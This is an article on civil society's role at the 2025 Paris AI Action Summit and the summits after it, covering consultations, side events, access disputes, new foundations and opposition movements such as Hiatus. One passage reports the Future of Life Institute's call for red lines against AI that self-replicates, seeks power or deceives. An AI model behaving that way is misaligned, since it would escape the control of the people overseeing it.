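# Civil society at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

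## The Paris summit and the consultations before it

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society organisations at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Civil society here means organisations outside government and business: NGOs, trade unions, charities, campaign groups, professional associations and, in many accounts, academics. The summit was the third in a series of government summits on AI. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. New Delhi followed in February 2026, and Geneva is due to host in 2027.

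The British government called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and focused narrowly on the risk that people might misuse the most capable AI systems or lose control of them. Twenty-eight countries, including France, signed a joint declaration there. Pouget (2024) observed in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that South Korea dropped the word "safety" from the name of the Seoul summit and added innovation and inclusion as pillars. Sixteen companies still signed voluntary safety commitments there.

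The Paris summit went much further in the same direction. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli, then a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, wrote that the British had capped attendance at 100 people representing 30 countries, while the French summit had more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. Caroli took "action" to mean adoption of AI. The main themes were investment, culture, environmental sustainability and wider access to the technology, including in poorer countries.

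The French government had reasons for the shift well before the summit. A government-appointed commission on AI had reported in March 2024 and, by Pouget's account, largely dismissed the gravest risks as hype. It suspected that rules justified by those risks would raise barriers to entry and so protect the dominant American companies. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, later organised the summit. Pouget thought the French message would appeal to the many countries that feared missing out on AI, but warned that France could not just deny the risks and would need its own account of how to handle them. Among civil society groups, unions and environmental organisations gained topics of their own on the agenda, while organisations working on severe risks lost the main subject of the first summit.

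The AI summits before Paris had offered limited access. *AI Governance* (2025), a report by the French digital policy think tank Renaissance Numérique, noted that events are usually among the more open places to discuss AI governance, but named the earlier AI summits as exceptions. In 2023, groups without a place at the Bletchley summit could turn to the AI Fringe, a separate programme of events set up by its partners to include communities that tended to be left out of the debate.

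### The five work streams

President Emmanuel Macron gave Bouverot the task in March 2024, according to AFNU (2025), the French association for the United Nations. Bouverot is an engineer and former company executive who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, a leading Paris university. Five envoys worked under her, each coordinating a working group, or "contact group", on one theme. The organisers described the groups in the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*:

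- Public interest AI, under Martin Tisné, planned a global platform for AI that serves the public, with shared datasets and open models. More than 200 people belonged to the group, which met three times.
- Future of work, under Sana de Courcelles, promoted social dialogue, meaning negotiation and consultation between employers, unions and governments. It also prepared a network of observatories to track what AI does to jobs. Almost 40 representatives took part.
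- Innovation and culture, under Roxanne Varza, wanted faster adoption of AI but also respect for copyright and payment for creators.
- Trust in AI, under Guillaume Poupard, dealt with safety, cybersecurity and the manipulation of information. More than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies joined its discussions.
- Global governance, under Henri Verdier, looked for ways to coordinate the many overlapping international initiatives. India co-chaired this group, which had 70 partners.

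Safety, the whole subject at Bletchley, had become part of one stream in five.

### Ways to take part before February 2025

A steering committee of governments and international institutions, with some representatives of academia, business and civil society, met five times and set the general direction of the contact groups. Official figures for the size of the committee and the contact groups differ. The press kit gives a figure of some 40 countries and institutions for the committee and more than 700 people for the groups, whereas the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives some 30 and more than 800. The groups met regularly from the summer of 2024, and the organisers published the groups' membership on the summit website.

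An organisation outside the groups could join one of five civil society meetings, which more than 500 organisations attended in total. It could also propose an event for the "Road to the Summit", a series of about 100 preparatory meetings around the world, or enter a project in a competition for public interest AI, from which the Paris Peace Forum selected about 50. These numbers measure attendance and do not show how much a group of 200 people could settle in three meetings.

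The broadest way to contribute was a public consultation, which opened on 18 September 2024. Five bodies ran it in partnership with the French presidency: a technology policy centre at Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure, the French Digital Council (CNNum, a body that advises the government), the non-profit The Future Society, and Make.org, which runs online platforms for civic participation. The insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent supported it. Make.org's *AI and Democracy* explained at the launch that members of the public could post proposals on Make.org and vote on other people's. Academics, research institutes and civil society organisations could send written contributions on the summit's themes.

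The organisers of the consultation planned to present their summary in December 2024, when the contact groups had already been at work for months and the five themes were set. Respondents could still hope to influence what each stream produced, but it was too late for them to choose the streams.

### What citizens and experts asked for

The citizens' part drew 11,661 participants, who cast 121,325 votes on proposals responding to the question of how to make AI serve the public good. The official report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), counts 575 proposals submitted and 502 validated, while Make.org's results page of the same title gives 649. Neither explains the difference. The analysis is based on the 502 validated proposals.

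The voters were volunteers, and they were older than the general population as measured by INSEE, the French statistics office. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population; those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% and make up 29%. The site took contributions only in English and French. The results probably reflect mainly the views of older people in France who already cared about the subject, although The Future Society spoke of citizens "worldwide".

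Make.org's analysts sorted the proposals by how people had voted and grouped similar ones into ideas. They counted an idea as popular if its proposals had more than 63% of votes in favour, and as controversial if they had less than 55% in favour and more than 20% against. They found 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

Four ideas about control and governance top Make.org's list of results. Monitoring the expansion of AI and defining its role in society won 86% support, harmonising ethics and global governance 85%, using AI to safeguard democracy (for instance by detecting fabricated news) 84%, and stronger legal frameworks 81%. The proposals on ethics and global governance included a global or European ethics committee and regular reports on AI modelled on those of the UN's climate panel. Another popular idea, supported by 27 proposals, was to restrict AI to particular uses. People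 were more willing to accept it in medical research than in schools, recruitment or weapons.

The idea with the most proposals, 56, was to use AI to simplify administrative procedures. The analysts classed it as controversial, and one typical version split voters evenly, 43% for and 43% against. A proposal to use AI as a "cost killer" in public administration lost by 40% to 44%. Fourteen proposals asked for an end to the use of AI. The analysts classed that idea as controversial too, but more voters supported than opposed one such proposal (49% to 39%) and another for an outright ban (44% to 38%). These votes took place some months before the coalition Hiatus formed in France to resist the mass deployment of AI.

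The Future Society led the expert part, with more than 200 contributors from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. It produced fifteen proposed deliverables for the summit. The society reported five priorities:

- On global governance, contributors wanted international scientific cooperation on AI risks, and mechanisms to give civil society and poorer countries a real part in decisions.
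- For safety standards, they proposed a public "report card" on whether AI companies keep their commitments, and clear thresholds at which oversight would begin.
- A global initiative on AI education and critical thinking would go together with an international task force on disruption to jobs.
- For the environment, they backed mandatory efficiency standards and a "GreenAI Leaderboard".
- They supported AI for public benefit in specific fields, such as healthcare, climate action and the fight against disinformation.

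These results had a fair amount in common with the published agenda. The French Foreign Ministry listed three objectives: access to independent, safe and reliable AI for many users, AI that does less harm to the environment, and global governance that is effective and inclusive. Governance was a high priority for both the organisers and the people consulted. The organisers gave the environment more weight than the public did, since only 5% of the citizens' proposals concerned it.

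The summit and the consultations before it differed on how fast AI should spread. One question in the AI Action Summit's press kit was how the world could "massively develop" AI technologies and uses in all countries, and the summit's innovation stream aimed to speed up adoption. Citizens' top priority was oversight of that expansion, and they were divided over automation in public services. The Future Society's summary was that its respondents favoured targeted use where the value of AI is clear. The summit and the consultations also differed on company accountability. Experts had asked for thresholds and a report card, while the summit offered, in the press kit's words, "an opportunity to take stock" of companies' existing voluntary commitments.

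### Demands on the eve of the summit

Some organisations also wrote to the hosts directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had been a civil society participant at Bletchley. It sent France interim recommendations in November 2024 and published the final version, *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), on 6 February. The institute's main concern was loss of control over AI. It argued that developers are trying to build systems that plan and pursue goals by themselves, and that governments will not act together on that risk until they agree on how severe it is. It therefore asked for a session for independent experts to discuss the risk, a live demonstration of a dangerous capability such as persuasion in an election, and a joint test of an advanced model by two countries' AI safety institutes. It also wanted time in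 the ministers' session for Chinese participants to present their research and practice.

The Future of Life Institute then called for governments to agree on red lines for five dangers: AI that replicates or improves itself, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives. It wanted companies that had signed the Seoul commitments to submit their safety plans for publication well before the summit. It also wanted France to persuade the leading companies to accept independent checks of their systems, and cited the expert consultation to support this request.

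For later summits, the institute suggested two tracks. One would deal with the governance of general-purpose AI and mainly involve the countries with critical AI capabilities and the large companies based there. The other would cover public interest uses. This split would have given safety its own forum again, but with fewer participants. The proposal is in tension with the institute's advice to France to balance companies and officials with academics and civil society, and even more so with other groups' demands.

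Those groups cared less about the topic than about their own standing. On 5 February more than 40 civil society figures, academics and experts put their names to an opinion piece that Renaissance Numérique had begun, Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance* (2025). By 14 February the number had passed 80, as Renaissance Numérique (2025) reported after the summit. The signatories came from very different camps. They included the directors of AlgorithmWatch and Wikimedia France, the American AI critic Gary Marcus, and Maxime Fournes, a co-founder of Pause IA, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. They asked for three measures:

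- Institutions should choose civil society members of expert groups through open and public procedures, and look beyond the best-established organisations.
- Those who ask for contributions should have a duty to respond to them and report what they did with them.
- Dedicated funds should pay for participation, because many organisations have very little money.

The second measure came from a fear of what the signatories called instrumentalisation. A host who invites NGOs gains legitimacy from their presence, whether or not the NGOs change anything. Renaissance Numérique and its co-signatories complained that institutions typically listen only after they have taken the decisions, "in a performative and tick-the-box manner". They praised the consultation before the summit but objected that involvement so often stops at consultation. A duty to respond would make instrumentalisation harder, since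 a host would have to show what had changed instead of pointing to the number of people consulted.

The argument drew on the think tank's longer report. Lenoir, Galissaire and Lucas, who wrote it, had organised three seminars on AI governance during 2024, in Geneva, Brussels and Paris. Participants divided decision-making into five stages: setting the agenda, drafting, validation, implementation and review. They found that civil society has many ways to influence the first and last stages, through campaigns, joint statements and critical reports, but few at validation, when institutions decide. They also ranked forums by how binding their results are, and put events at the bottom. By that ranking, even a wide-open summit gives outsiders only modest influence. Renaissance Numérique added that people who answer official consultations rarely learn how policymakers used their input.

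Bouverot called the summit "unprecedented in its inclusiveness" and cited the 700 members of the contact groups and a further consultation of 800 companies and civil society organisations. In the AI Action Summit's press kit, the organisers promised that "no subject will be avoided" and said that civil society must have a full part in the global governance of AI. They had already partly carried out the first of the three measures by publishing the membership of the contact groups.

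In these texts, inclusiveness also meant wider access to AI and a voice for more countries, since only seven took part in all the main international initiatives on AI and 119 took part in none. France could keep the promise of a voice for more countries by inviting more governments, without giving NGOs any more say. The terms for inviting private sector and civil society guests were looser than the promise of inclusiveness. According to the press kit, they were invited "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit" and for their wish to contribute to the debate. Read literally, this favoured organisations that already agreed with the summit's aims. When the opinion piece appeared, five days before the opening, its signatories still did not know which civil society organisations would be admitted or what those organisations could do there.

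## Side events and access to the summit

Organisations without an invitation to the Grand Palais could still meet elsewhere in Paris that week. Caroli of CSIS put the number of side events at around 100 over about ten days, some organised by the French government and others by independent groups. Renaissance Numérique reported 70 on 11 February alone. Companies also held events, including an OpenAI session on the economics of AI at Station F, a start-up campus, where the French labour minister gave the closing remarks. Caroli wrote that industry and investors came to show products and find business, while everyone else seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

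### What the side events discussed

On 7 February, three days before the summit opened, the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) and the French Digital Council (Conseil national du numérique) held a citizens' morning in the CESE's chamber. The CESE is a constitutional assembly that represents organised civil society in France. *IA : la voie citoyenne* ("AI: the citizens' path"), the Digital Council's published record of the event, describes two debates in which everyone spoke from the floor on an equal footing. The organisers feared that talk about technology around the summit would overshadow the effects AI was already having on citizens and employees.

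The first debate dealt with public services. Axel Dauchez, president of Make.org, said that people in the pre-summit consultation wanted AI to support human decisions in those services, not replace them. The city of Paris described its own consultation, which included a citizens' day in January that drew more than 700 people. The priorities that emerged included assessing AI projects before they start and involving civil society in monitoring them. Those who testified in the second debate included a tax officials' union, a translators' group and a researcher on warehouse work. They linked insecure jobs and a loss of meaning at work to automated systems that employers had introduced without consulting staff.

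Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, opened the morning and called AI a democratic and political question as well as an economic one. She also said that people would not adopt an innovation that frightened them. For the government, then, dialogue was partly a means to faster adoption. The organisers instead wanted it to give citizens and workers influence over decisions about the technology.

The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS) also took place just before the summit. A technology policy centre at Sciences Po, one of the bodies behind the consultation, welcomed nearly 300 academics, civil society experts and activists. They presented cases in which members of the public had helped to develop, study or evaluate AI systems. Two advisers to the centre, Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), set out the thinking behind the event in *Civil Society*. They argued that governments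 have become dependent on AI companies and consultants at every step of policymaking because they cannot afford the same talent, and that companies promise the economic growth governments need on condition that regulation stays light. In their view, most countries would gain from common rules, but each is tempted to favour its own industry.

Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro treated this as a problem in game theory. When players are stuck in an outcome that is bad for all of them, adding another player can move them, and they proposed adding civil society. They compared it to the Third Estate, which represented at least 97% of the French population but had only one vote in three at the Estates General of 1789. The comparison overstates civil society's position in Paris, where it had no vote at all. An additional player changes a game only if the others need something from it. Bommelaer de Leusse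 and Noro partly conceded this when they listed what civil society still lacked: comparable methods across countries, alliances with sympathetic regulators, and funding secure enough to keep it independent.

On the morning of 11 February, Renaissance Numérique and six partners, among them The Future Society, Wikimedia France and the campaign group Avaaz, held an official side event on civil society's influence. Nearly 100 experts took part, either at a law firm's offices or online. Sarah Andrew of Avaaz described cases in which AI had harmed people. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, explained how such ratings could hold the companies to account, and Zakariyau Yusuf of the Tech Governance Project spoke about the role of African organisations. Renaissance Numérique also presented the three demands from its opinion piece. Participants then worked on a "wish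 list" for the organisers of later summits. In the programme, Renaissance Numérique had asked them to consider whether the Paris organisers had involved civil society meaningfully before and during the summit. The next day, around 30 people met again at a "recovery brunch" to share their impressions and plan joint work.

That afternoon, a different group met at Public AI Network's *Public AI Congress*, a 90-minute official side event, to discuss what a public alternative to commercial AI would consist of. The organisers included the British think tank Chatham House, a foundation of the Internet Archive and the American advocacy group Public Knowledge. The programme listed speakers from public or academic bodies in Sweden, Germany, Switzerland, Spain and Finland that were already building models, datasets or open software. The event was meant to help these bodies compare progress and find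 what they could share, from computing power to auditing.

AI safety was also discussed mainly at the side events. Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, had led the first *International AI Safety Report*, which came out a week before the summit. Caroli described him as "omnipresent" at the side events, some of which focused on loss of human control. On the evening of 11 February he presented the report at a discussion that Renaissance Numérique held with the think tank Impact AI on what AI evaluators could learn from aviation, nuclear energy and genome editing, where people have been measuring serious risks for much longer. Microsoft's head of responsible AI, the director of Singapore's AI safety institute and an official of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sat on the panel.

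Company and government officials talked about safety in Paris, but mostly away from the main stage. Many companies had written the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but Caroli noted that none presented one at the summit. The hosts of the side events did not all share Bengio's level of concern. Four days before the evening discussion, the general manager of Renaissance Numérique answered the question of whether AI is an existential threat with "Yes and no, but mostly no."

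### The dispute over invitations

As the summit began, Amnesty International (2025) criticised the organisers for failing to support human rights advocates who needed visas, particularly those from the global majority (Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East). Damini Satija, who directs Amnesty's work on technology and human rights, called civil society's part in the main agenda "wholly inadequate".

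Two digital rights groups that did get in made similar complaints. Access Now (2025), an international organisation, attended with some of its partners, mainly from the EU. It regretted that France had invited few civil society organisations, especially from the global majority, and had favoured speakers from technology companies. TEDIC, from Paraguay, sent its executive director, Maricarmen Sequera, who considered the summit one of the most relevant events she had attended. But TEDIC reported that Latin America was largely absent, while the African Union had a notable presence. It found the panels on human rights few, shallow and dominated by large companies. Derechos Digitales, another Latin American group, observed that most representatives came from Europe and North America.

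Neither Access Now nor TEDIC said how many organisations were invited, and the official attendance figure does not separate NGOs from companies and officials. Both groups relied on what their own staff saw. Their accounts deserve some weight because they attended the summit and so were not complaining about their own exclusion. Amnesty's point about visas is the most specific, since visa problems can keep an invited organisation from reaching Paris.

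Others had a better impression of the summit. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences of the same name, was an official participant and spoke on a panel about international AI governance. In *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* (2025), it reported "a welcome diversity of civil society voices on panels and in workshops". Many fellow organisations had told it that the tone differed markedly from that of the summits in Britain and South Korea. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told the trade publication Computer Weekly for its *AI Action Summit review* that the French had done a good job of "broadening the tent". She gave much of the credit to the fringe events, where people could speak more freely and voice their anger at how few companies control the market.

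The two assessments use different standards. Almost any summit would look open compared with Bletchley, which had a short guest list. Amnesty and Access Now measured Paris against an equal dialogue with the people whom AI harms, and by that standard it fell well short. A summit can include more NGOs than ever before and still give them a small share of the speaking time or little influence on the outcome.

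Creative Commons acknowledged that NGOs neither draft the declarations nor sit in the negotiating room, but argued that they must bring their perspectives anyway: "If we aren't there, then nobody is." Governments and companies already have representatives at the summit, but without NGOs no one there has the job of speaking for the public. This argument is strongest when participants can still be persuaded, and weaker when the hosts mainly want NGOs in the audience, the danger Renaissance Numérique had warned about. Creative Commons found the leaders' statements on the public interest "repeated but vague".

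*AI Countergovernance* (Attard-Frost, Brandusescu and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers who had taken part in PAIRS, reached a much harsher conclusion. It argued that governments and companies in Paris often co-opted the language of "participatory" and "public interest" AI for their own economic and security aims. The political theorist Rikki John Dean had used "countergovernance" to mean citizens' organised opposition to state power. Attard-Frost extended the term to include resistance by communities and workers to official AI governance that does not serve them.

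Attard-Frost and colleagues' main example was Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill the government introduced in 2022. Critics objected that the government had consulted industry extensively and the public too little, and that the bill left key terms such as "high-impact system" vague. Unions, advocacy groups and researchers wrote open letters, proposed amendments and alternatives, and briefed journalists. The bill stalled in committee and died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. Attard-Frost and colleagues drew three lessons from the campaign: opposition grows out of personal relationships and temporary coalitions, local initiatives can be more effective than national ones, and communities should build their own knowledge of AI instead of relying on official literacy campaigns. They pointed to Toronto, where residents had resisted a "smart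 city" project by a sister company of Google.

Countergovernance can include taking part in official processes. The Canadian campaigners opposed the government's bill by submitting briefs to the parliamentary committee, and two of the essay's four authors testified before the committee. The example has limits as a model for a summit, however. Opponents can block a bill by delaying it, and this one died when the parliamentary session ended, but there is little to block at a summit that produces a voluntary declaration. The bill's failure also left Canada without a law that many of the critics had wanted in a stronger form.

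### Current AI and the environmental coalition

Participants who defended the summit could point to new institutions, above all Current AI, a foundation for public interest AI. Martin Tisné, who had led the summit's work stream on public interest AI, founded it. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists the core partners as the French government, Google, the software company Salesforce and four philanthropic bodies: the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations and AI Collaborative. Together they announced $400 million. Eight other governments, including those of Chile, Kenya and Germany, promised support. The foundation planned to widen access to data, fund open-source tools, and develop ways to audit AI and measure its effects on society and the environment.

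Access Now welcomed the launch and asked the foundation to fund digital rights movements. Most doubts concerned its independence. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, expected funders to pull it in different directions, so much would depend on who sat on its board. Gaia Marcus, the institute's director, wanted a wide range of funders and full openness about the foundation's spending, and warned against "public interest washing". Creative Commons argued that philanthropy could not pay for something that was about to become public infrastructure, and that governments would have to invest.

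People also disagreed about what "public interest" meant. Nyalleng Moorosi of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Computer Weekly that a "public" AI might still run on private companies' cloud services, under contracts that leave it unclear who owns the data. Abeba Birhane, who heads an AI accountability laboratory, objected more fundamentally that such initiatives mostly amount to giving the public more AI. Fortune (2025) likewise saw the foundation as France's effort to frame AI policy around opportunities and not only risks.

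Current AI had only just begun to spend its money by July 2026, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). France had contributed €100 million, and total commitments were a little over $400 million, hardly more than at the launch. The foundation's goal was $2.5 billion over five years. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, stressed that its funders expected no financial return.

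Current AI's products were still at an early stage. Digital India's *Making AI for Everyone* describes a session at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026 that featured a prototype of a multilingual open-source device, which Current AI had developed with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme. According to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI*, the device runs several AI models without an internet connection and supports more than 22 languages. The foundation has also launched Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that uses the Swiss open model Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* presents it as the first milestone in a 12-month effort to build a complete product from open-source parts. Because the device works offline, it partly addresses Moorosi's worry about private clouds. Birhane's objection still applies, because both products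 extend access to AI, while the parts of the plan that would have constrained AI were auditing and accountability.

The Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI had no comparable funds. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, led it. It had 91 partners at its launch, including 37 technology companies, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Access Now objected that a non-binding body without financial commitments was weak from the outset. In its 2026 briefing for newcomers, the coalition, now called the Coalition for Sustainable AI, describes itself as an informal network that has no legal status and asks its members for no money.

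The Coalition for Sustainable AI has grown to about 220 members, and 23 countries and international organisations support it. Its main products are a members' directory and an online inventory of projects, with 25 on reducing AI's footprint and 41 on using AI to help the environment. It is working with standards bodies on common ways to measure AI's environmental costs, and planned a guide to public procurement for the second half of 2026. At the New Delhi summit, 22 countries backed voluntary principles on efficient AI, which the coalition lists among the initiatives it promotes. The summit's working group on efficiency produced a competition to compress AI models so that they use less energy.

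The most formal result came from the UN Environment Assembly, which adopted a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI in December 2025. The Coalition for Sustainable AI reported that Kenya, one of its founding members, had proposed the resolution, though it is hard to tell how much the coalition itself contributed. More than 100 civil society organisations, including TEDIC, had asked in a joint statement for firm limits on AI's use of resources and an end to fossil fuels in its supply chain. The coalition can spread better methods, but it has no binding authority and cannot impose either demand.

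### New Delhi and the plans for Geneva

India's summit in February 2026 was far more open, and was the first in the series that did not require an invitation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives the recorded attendance as 600,000. The government set up working groups and included civil society sessions in the main programme. PAIRS again took place alongside the summit. The Global Network Initiative, a digital rights alliance of companies, NGOs, academics and investors, and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders from the global majority to the city, and held their own event for more than 400 people.

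Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society was not allowed to attend the leaders' day, when the Prime Minister spoke and heads of state and senior executives were present. Alanoca and Okolo reported the same exclusion. They added that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept other people away, and that the organisers had put the only all-women panel in a distant room in the last session of the last day. They also observed that side events such as PAIRS have become more formal as the official summits have narrowed their focus. These events now give people left out of the main agenda better places to meet, but they are still separate from the meetings where governments make decisions.

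Hickok and colleagues, who work for the two organisations behind the Delhi event, call this the "participation paradox". Summits increasingly invite civil society to speak but exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. They attribute this partly to how the series is run. It has no secretariat and no open procedure for choosing hosts, so NGOs learn late where and how they can take part. Switzerland's role as host for 2027, for example, was confirmed only in New Delhi. No one checks at each summit whether governments have kept the promises they made at the previous one, so an NGO that wins a commitment cannot count on anyone following it up.

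For the Geneva summit, Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) calls for regular open consultations on a published timetable, and for working groups or steering committees through which outsiders can help shape the agenda and draft the outcomes. It also recommends that hosts help with visas and travel, and that they publish the submissions they receive with summaries of how these affected the final decisions. Before the Paris summit, Renaissance Numérique and its co-signatories had demanded something close to this last measure, a duty to respond. Steering committees are a less obvious remedy, because Paris had one with civil society members, and Hickok and colleagues judged the impact of its committee and working groups "variable".

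On 6 May 2026 the two organisations held an online workshop with the Swiss Federal Office of Communications for more than 65 participants from five regions. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that the most consistent request was for travel funding and help obtaining visas, an obstacle Amnesty had also raised in Paris. Participants also wanted a public register listing each commitment, who is responsible for it and its deadline, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. The North American group thought a simple tracker might be a more realistic start than a full system of annual reviews. Latin American participants warned that the number of overlapping AI meetings had become a problem, a serious one for organisations that can afford to attend only a few.

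The Swiss government has shown some interest in such advice. Its foreign ministry worked with Connected by Data, which published *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026), on a workshop about giving citizens a voice in Geneva, the first in a series. At the May workshop, the communications office said that participation from poorer countries was a priority and that it wanted to give the series more continuity. It was aiming for the second quarter of 2027 but had not settled the date, format or scope.

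## The counter-summit, the Hiatus coalition and the unions

Most hosts of side events wanted a larger part in the official process, but other groups objected to the summit's overall direction. Some of these groups met on the afternoon of 10 February 2025 at the Théâtre de la Concorde, about 400 metres from the Grand Palais. They called their event "Pour un humanisme de notre temps" ("For a humanism of our time") and billed it as a counter-summit.

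### An afternoon at the Théâtre de la Concorde

The philosopher Éric Sadin, who has written about ten books on digital technology, conceived the counter-summit. The National Union of Journalists (SNJ) organised it with him, through Éric Barbier, its specialist on generative AI. An advance notice in Nouvel Hay (2025) announced about twenty speakers, from teachers to dubbing actors, who would describe how AI was already affecting their daily work.

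Nineteen organisations of authors and artists backed the counter-summit in a joint statement by the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025), an alliance of their unions and associations. Their members included literary and audiovisual translators, screenwriters, composers, photographers and illustrators. The programme had seven themes: environment, education, public services, writing, information, image and voice. The signatories accused the official summit of promoting AI without critical thought, and said they opposed the plundering of creative works, insecure jobs and cultural impoverishment.

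The counter-summit almost certainly lasted one afternoon, on 10 February. In a statement dated that day, the Intersyndicale said the summit was "today and tomorrow" and the counter-summit "this afternoon". The event listing in Outgoing's *Contre-sommet de l’IA* (2025) also gives only 10 February. *Sommet IA* (Pillaudin, 2025), an article for an art newspaper, dates the counter-summit to 10 and 11 February, but its photo caption gives only 10 February. Pillaudin probably gave the counter-summit the summit's dates by mistake.

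Pillaudin counted about thirty speakers, who warned of a "forced march" towards AI in the cultural industries. The actor Vincent Elbaz said that scripts written partly by ChatGPT were in circulation, and admitted to acting in films that used AI for some scenes. Pillaudin regretted that nobody from contemporary art came. At the Grand Palais, meanwhile, guests talked beneath huge screens showing works artists had made with AI.

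Union representatives gave the most detailed testimony, which VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) recorded:

- Sandrine Larizza of the CGT union works at France Travail, the public employment service. She said that generative AI now answered jobseekers' emails in place of staff and sent them a mass of cut-price subcontracting offers. In her view, management used AI to cut staff and make the rest work faster, while users got less help. France Travail had announced a partnership with the French AI company Mistral a few days earlier.
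- Marie Vairon, general secretary of the Sud PTT union at the post office and its bank, reported around 40 AI projects on trial with postal workers. A tool for schedules and simpler tasks, on trial since 2020 and in general use since 2023, had given results that were "not conclusive". The bank's conversational robot, Lucy, handled some 300,000 calls a month, and Vairon worried that generative AI would next coach the bank's advisers.
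- Habib El Kettani of Solidaires Informatique, a union for IT workers, described automation that had been going on for about ten years and had sped up since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.
- Stéphanie de Vanssay, who advises the teachers' branch of the UNSA union federation on digital matters, said that pupils were using AI "whether we like it or not". She considered it urgent to explain to some 12 million of them how to use the tools and why.

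These figures measure how widely employers have introduced AI, not jobs lost or the quality of service, and the speakers had an interest in the matter. Still, they worked with the tools or represented people who did, and the summit had few such speakers. Their aims varied. Larizza objected to what AI was doing to her profession, while de Vanssay wanted schools to teach pupils to use it critically.

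### The Hiatus manifesto

A second group of opponents, the Hiatus coalition, had gone public a few days before. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net initiated the coalition by circulating a draft manifesto among its contacts. Le Monde published the text on 6 February as an opinion piece, *L’intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025). The complete version, Hiatus' *L’IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux* ("AI against human, social and environmental rights"), has first signatories from 22 organisations. These include the Human Rights League (LDH), Attac France, the union federation Solidaires, the secondary teachers' union SNES-FSU, a magistrates' union, a lawyers' union, environmental groups, the free software association Framasoft, and the farmers' cooperative L'Atelier Paysan.

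The manifesto begins with a concession. Some specific applications of AI might serve the general interest, and the signatories do not prejudge them. Their target is mass deployment, and they give four kinds of reason against it:

- *Resources.* Technology multinationals and the military-industrial complex built AI by accumulating data, capital and materials. Its growth requires more chips and data centres, and so more mining, water and energy.
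- *Labour.* The industry exploits the workers who build and maintain its infrastructure, particularly in poorer countries. In occupations from farming to the arts, AI takes away skills and workers' control over their tools, and strengthens managers.
- *Rights.* Institutions usually impose AI without real regard for human rights, and it worsens discrimination by gender, class and race.
- *Public services.* AI goes together with austerity. Governments are also handing over important tasks in health and education although nobody yet knows the long-term effects.

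If these harms come from the scale of deployment, making each system a little safer will not remove them. This helps to explain why Hiatus rejects the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The signatories argue that governments present the Act as effective regulation when its real aim is to promote a growing market. They also reject the argument that Europe must compete with the United States and China. They think Europe has probably lost that race already, and that competing would be dangerous anyway because AI speeds up ecological disaster and concentrates power. They therefore demand democratic control of the technology and a "drastic limitation" of its uses.

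The argument about the race is the less important of the two, since the signatories would presumably oppose the same policies if Europe were winning. Their judgement of the AI Act is one-sided. The Act does aim to support the European market, but it also prohibits some practices, such as social scoring, and those prohibitions began to apply on 2 February, four days before the opinion piece. The manifesto's largest gap is that it does not say which uses should survive the drastic limitation it demands, or who would decide.

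Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a French network engineer who generally agrees with the organisations in Hiatus, argued in *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?* ("Should we criticise AI?") that the manifesto wrongly blames AI for faults of digital technology in general (Bortzmeyer, 2025). Governments had damaged public services by moving them online long before ChatGPT, he wrote, citing an official report on the website where foreigners apply for residence permits. He thought the manifesto suggested that things were more or less fine until AI brought a sudden break, which is also what AI's most enthusiastic promoters believe. He called "AI" mainly a marketing term with no precise definition, and considered it a mistake to treat it as a separate phenomenon.

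The manifesto's first paragraph partly answers this objection. It treats the promises about AI as a continuation of more than fifty years of rhetoric about computerisation, so the signatories did not think the trouble began with ChatGPT. El Kettani's testimony about a decade of automation also fits this longer history. But Bortzmeyer has a point about remedies. If austerity and badly designed websites cause much of the damage, limiting AI would leave that damage in place. His objection is much weaker for data centres, the subject of Hiatus's first campaign, because AI has created new demand for buildings, water and power.

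### The campaign against the data-centre law

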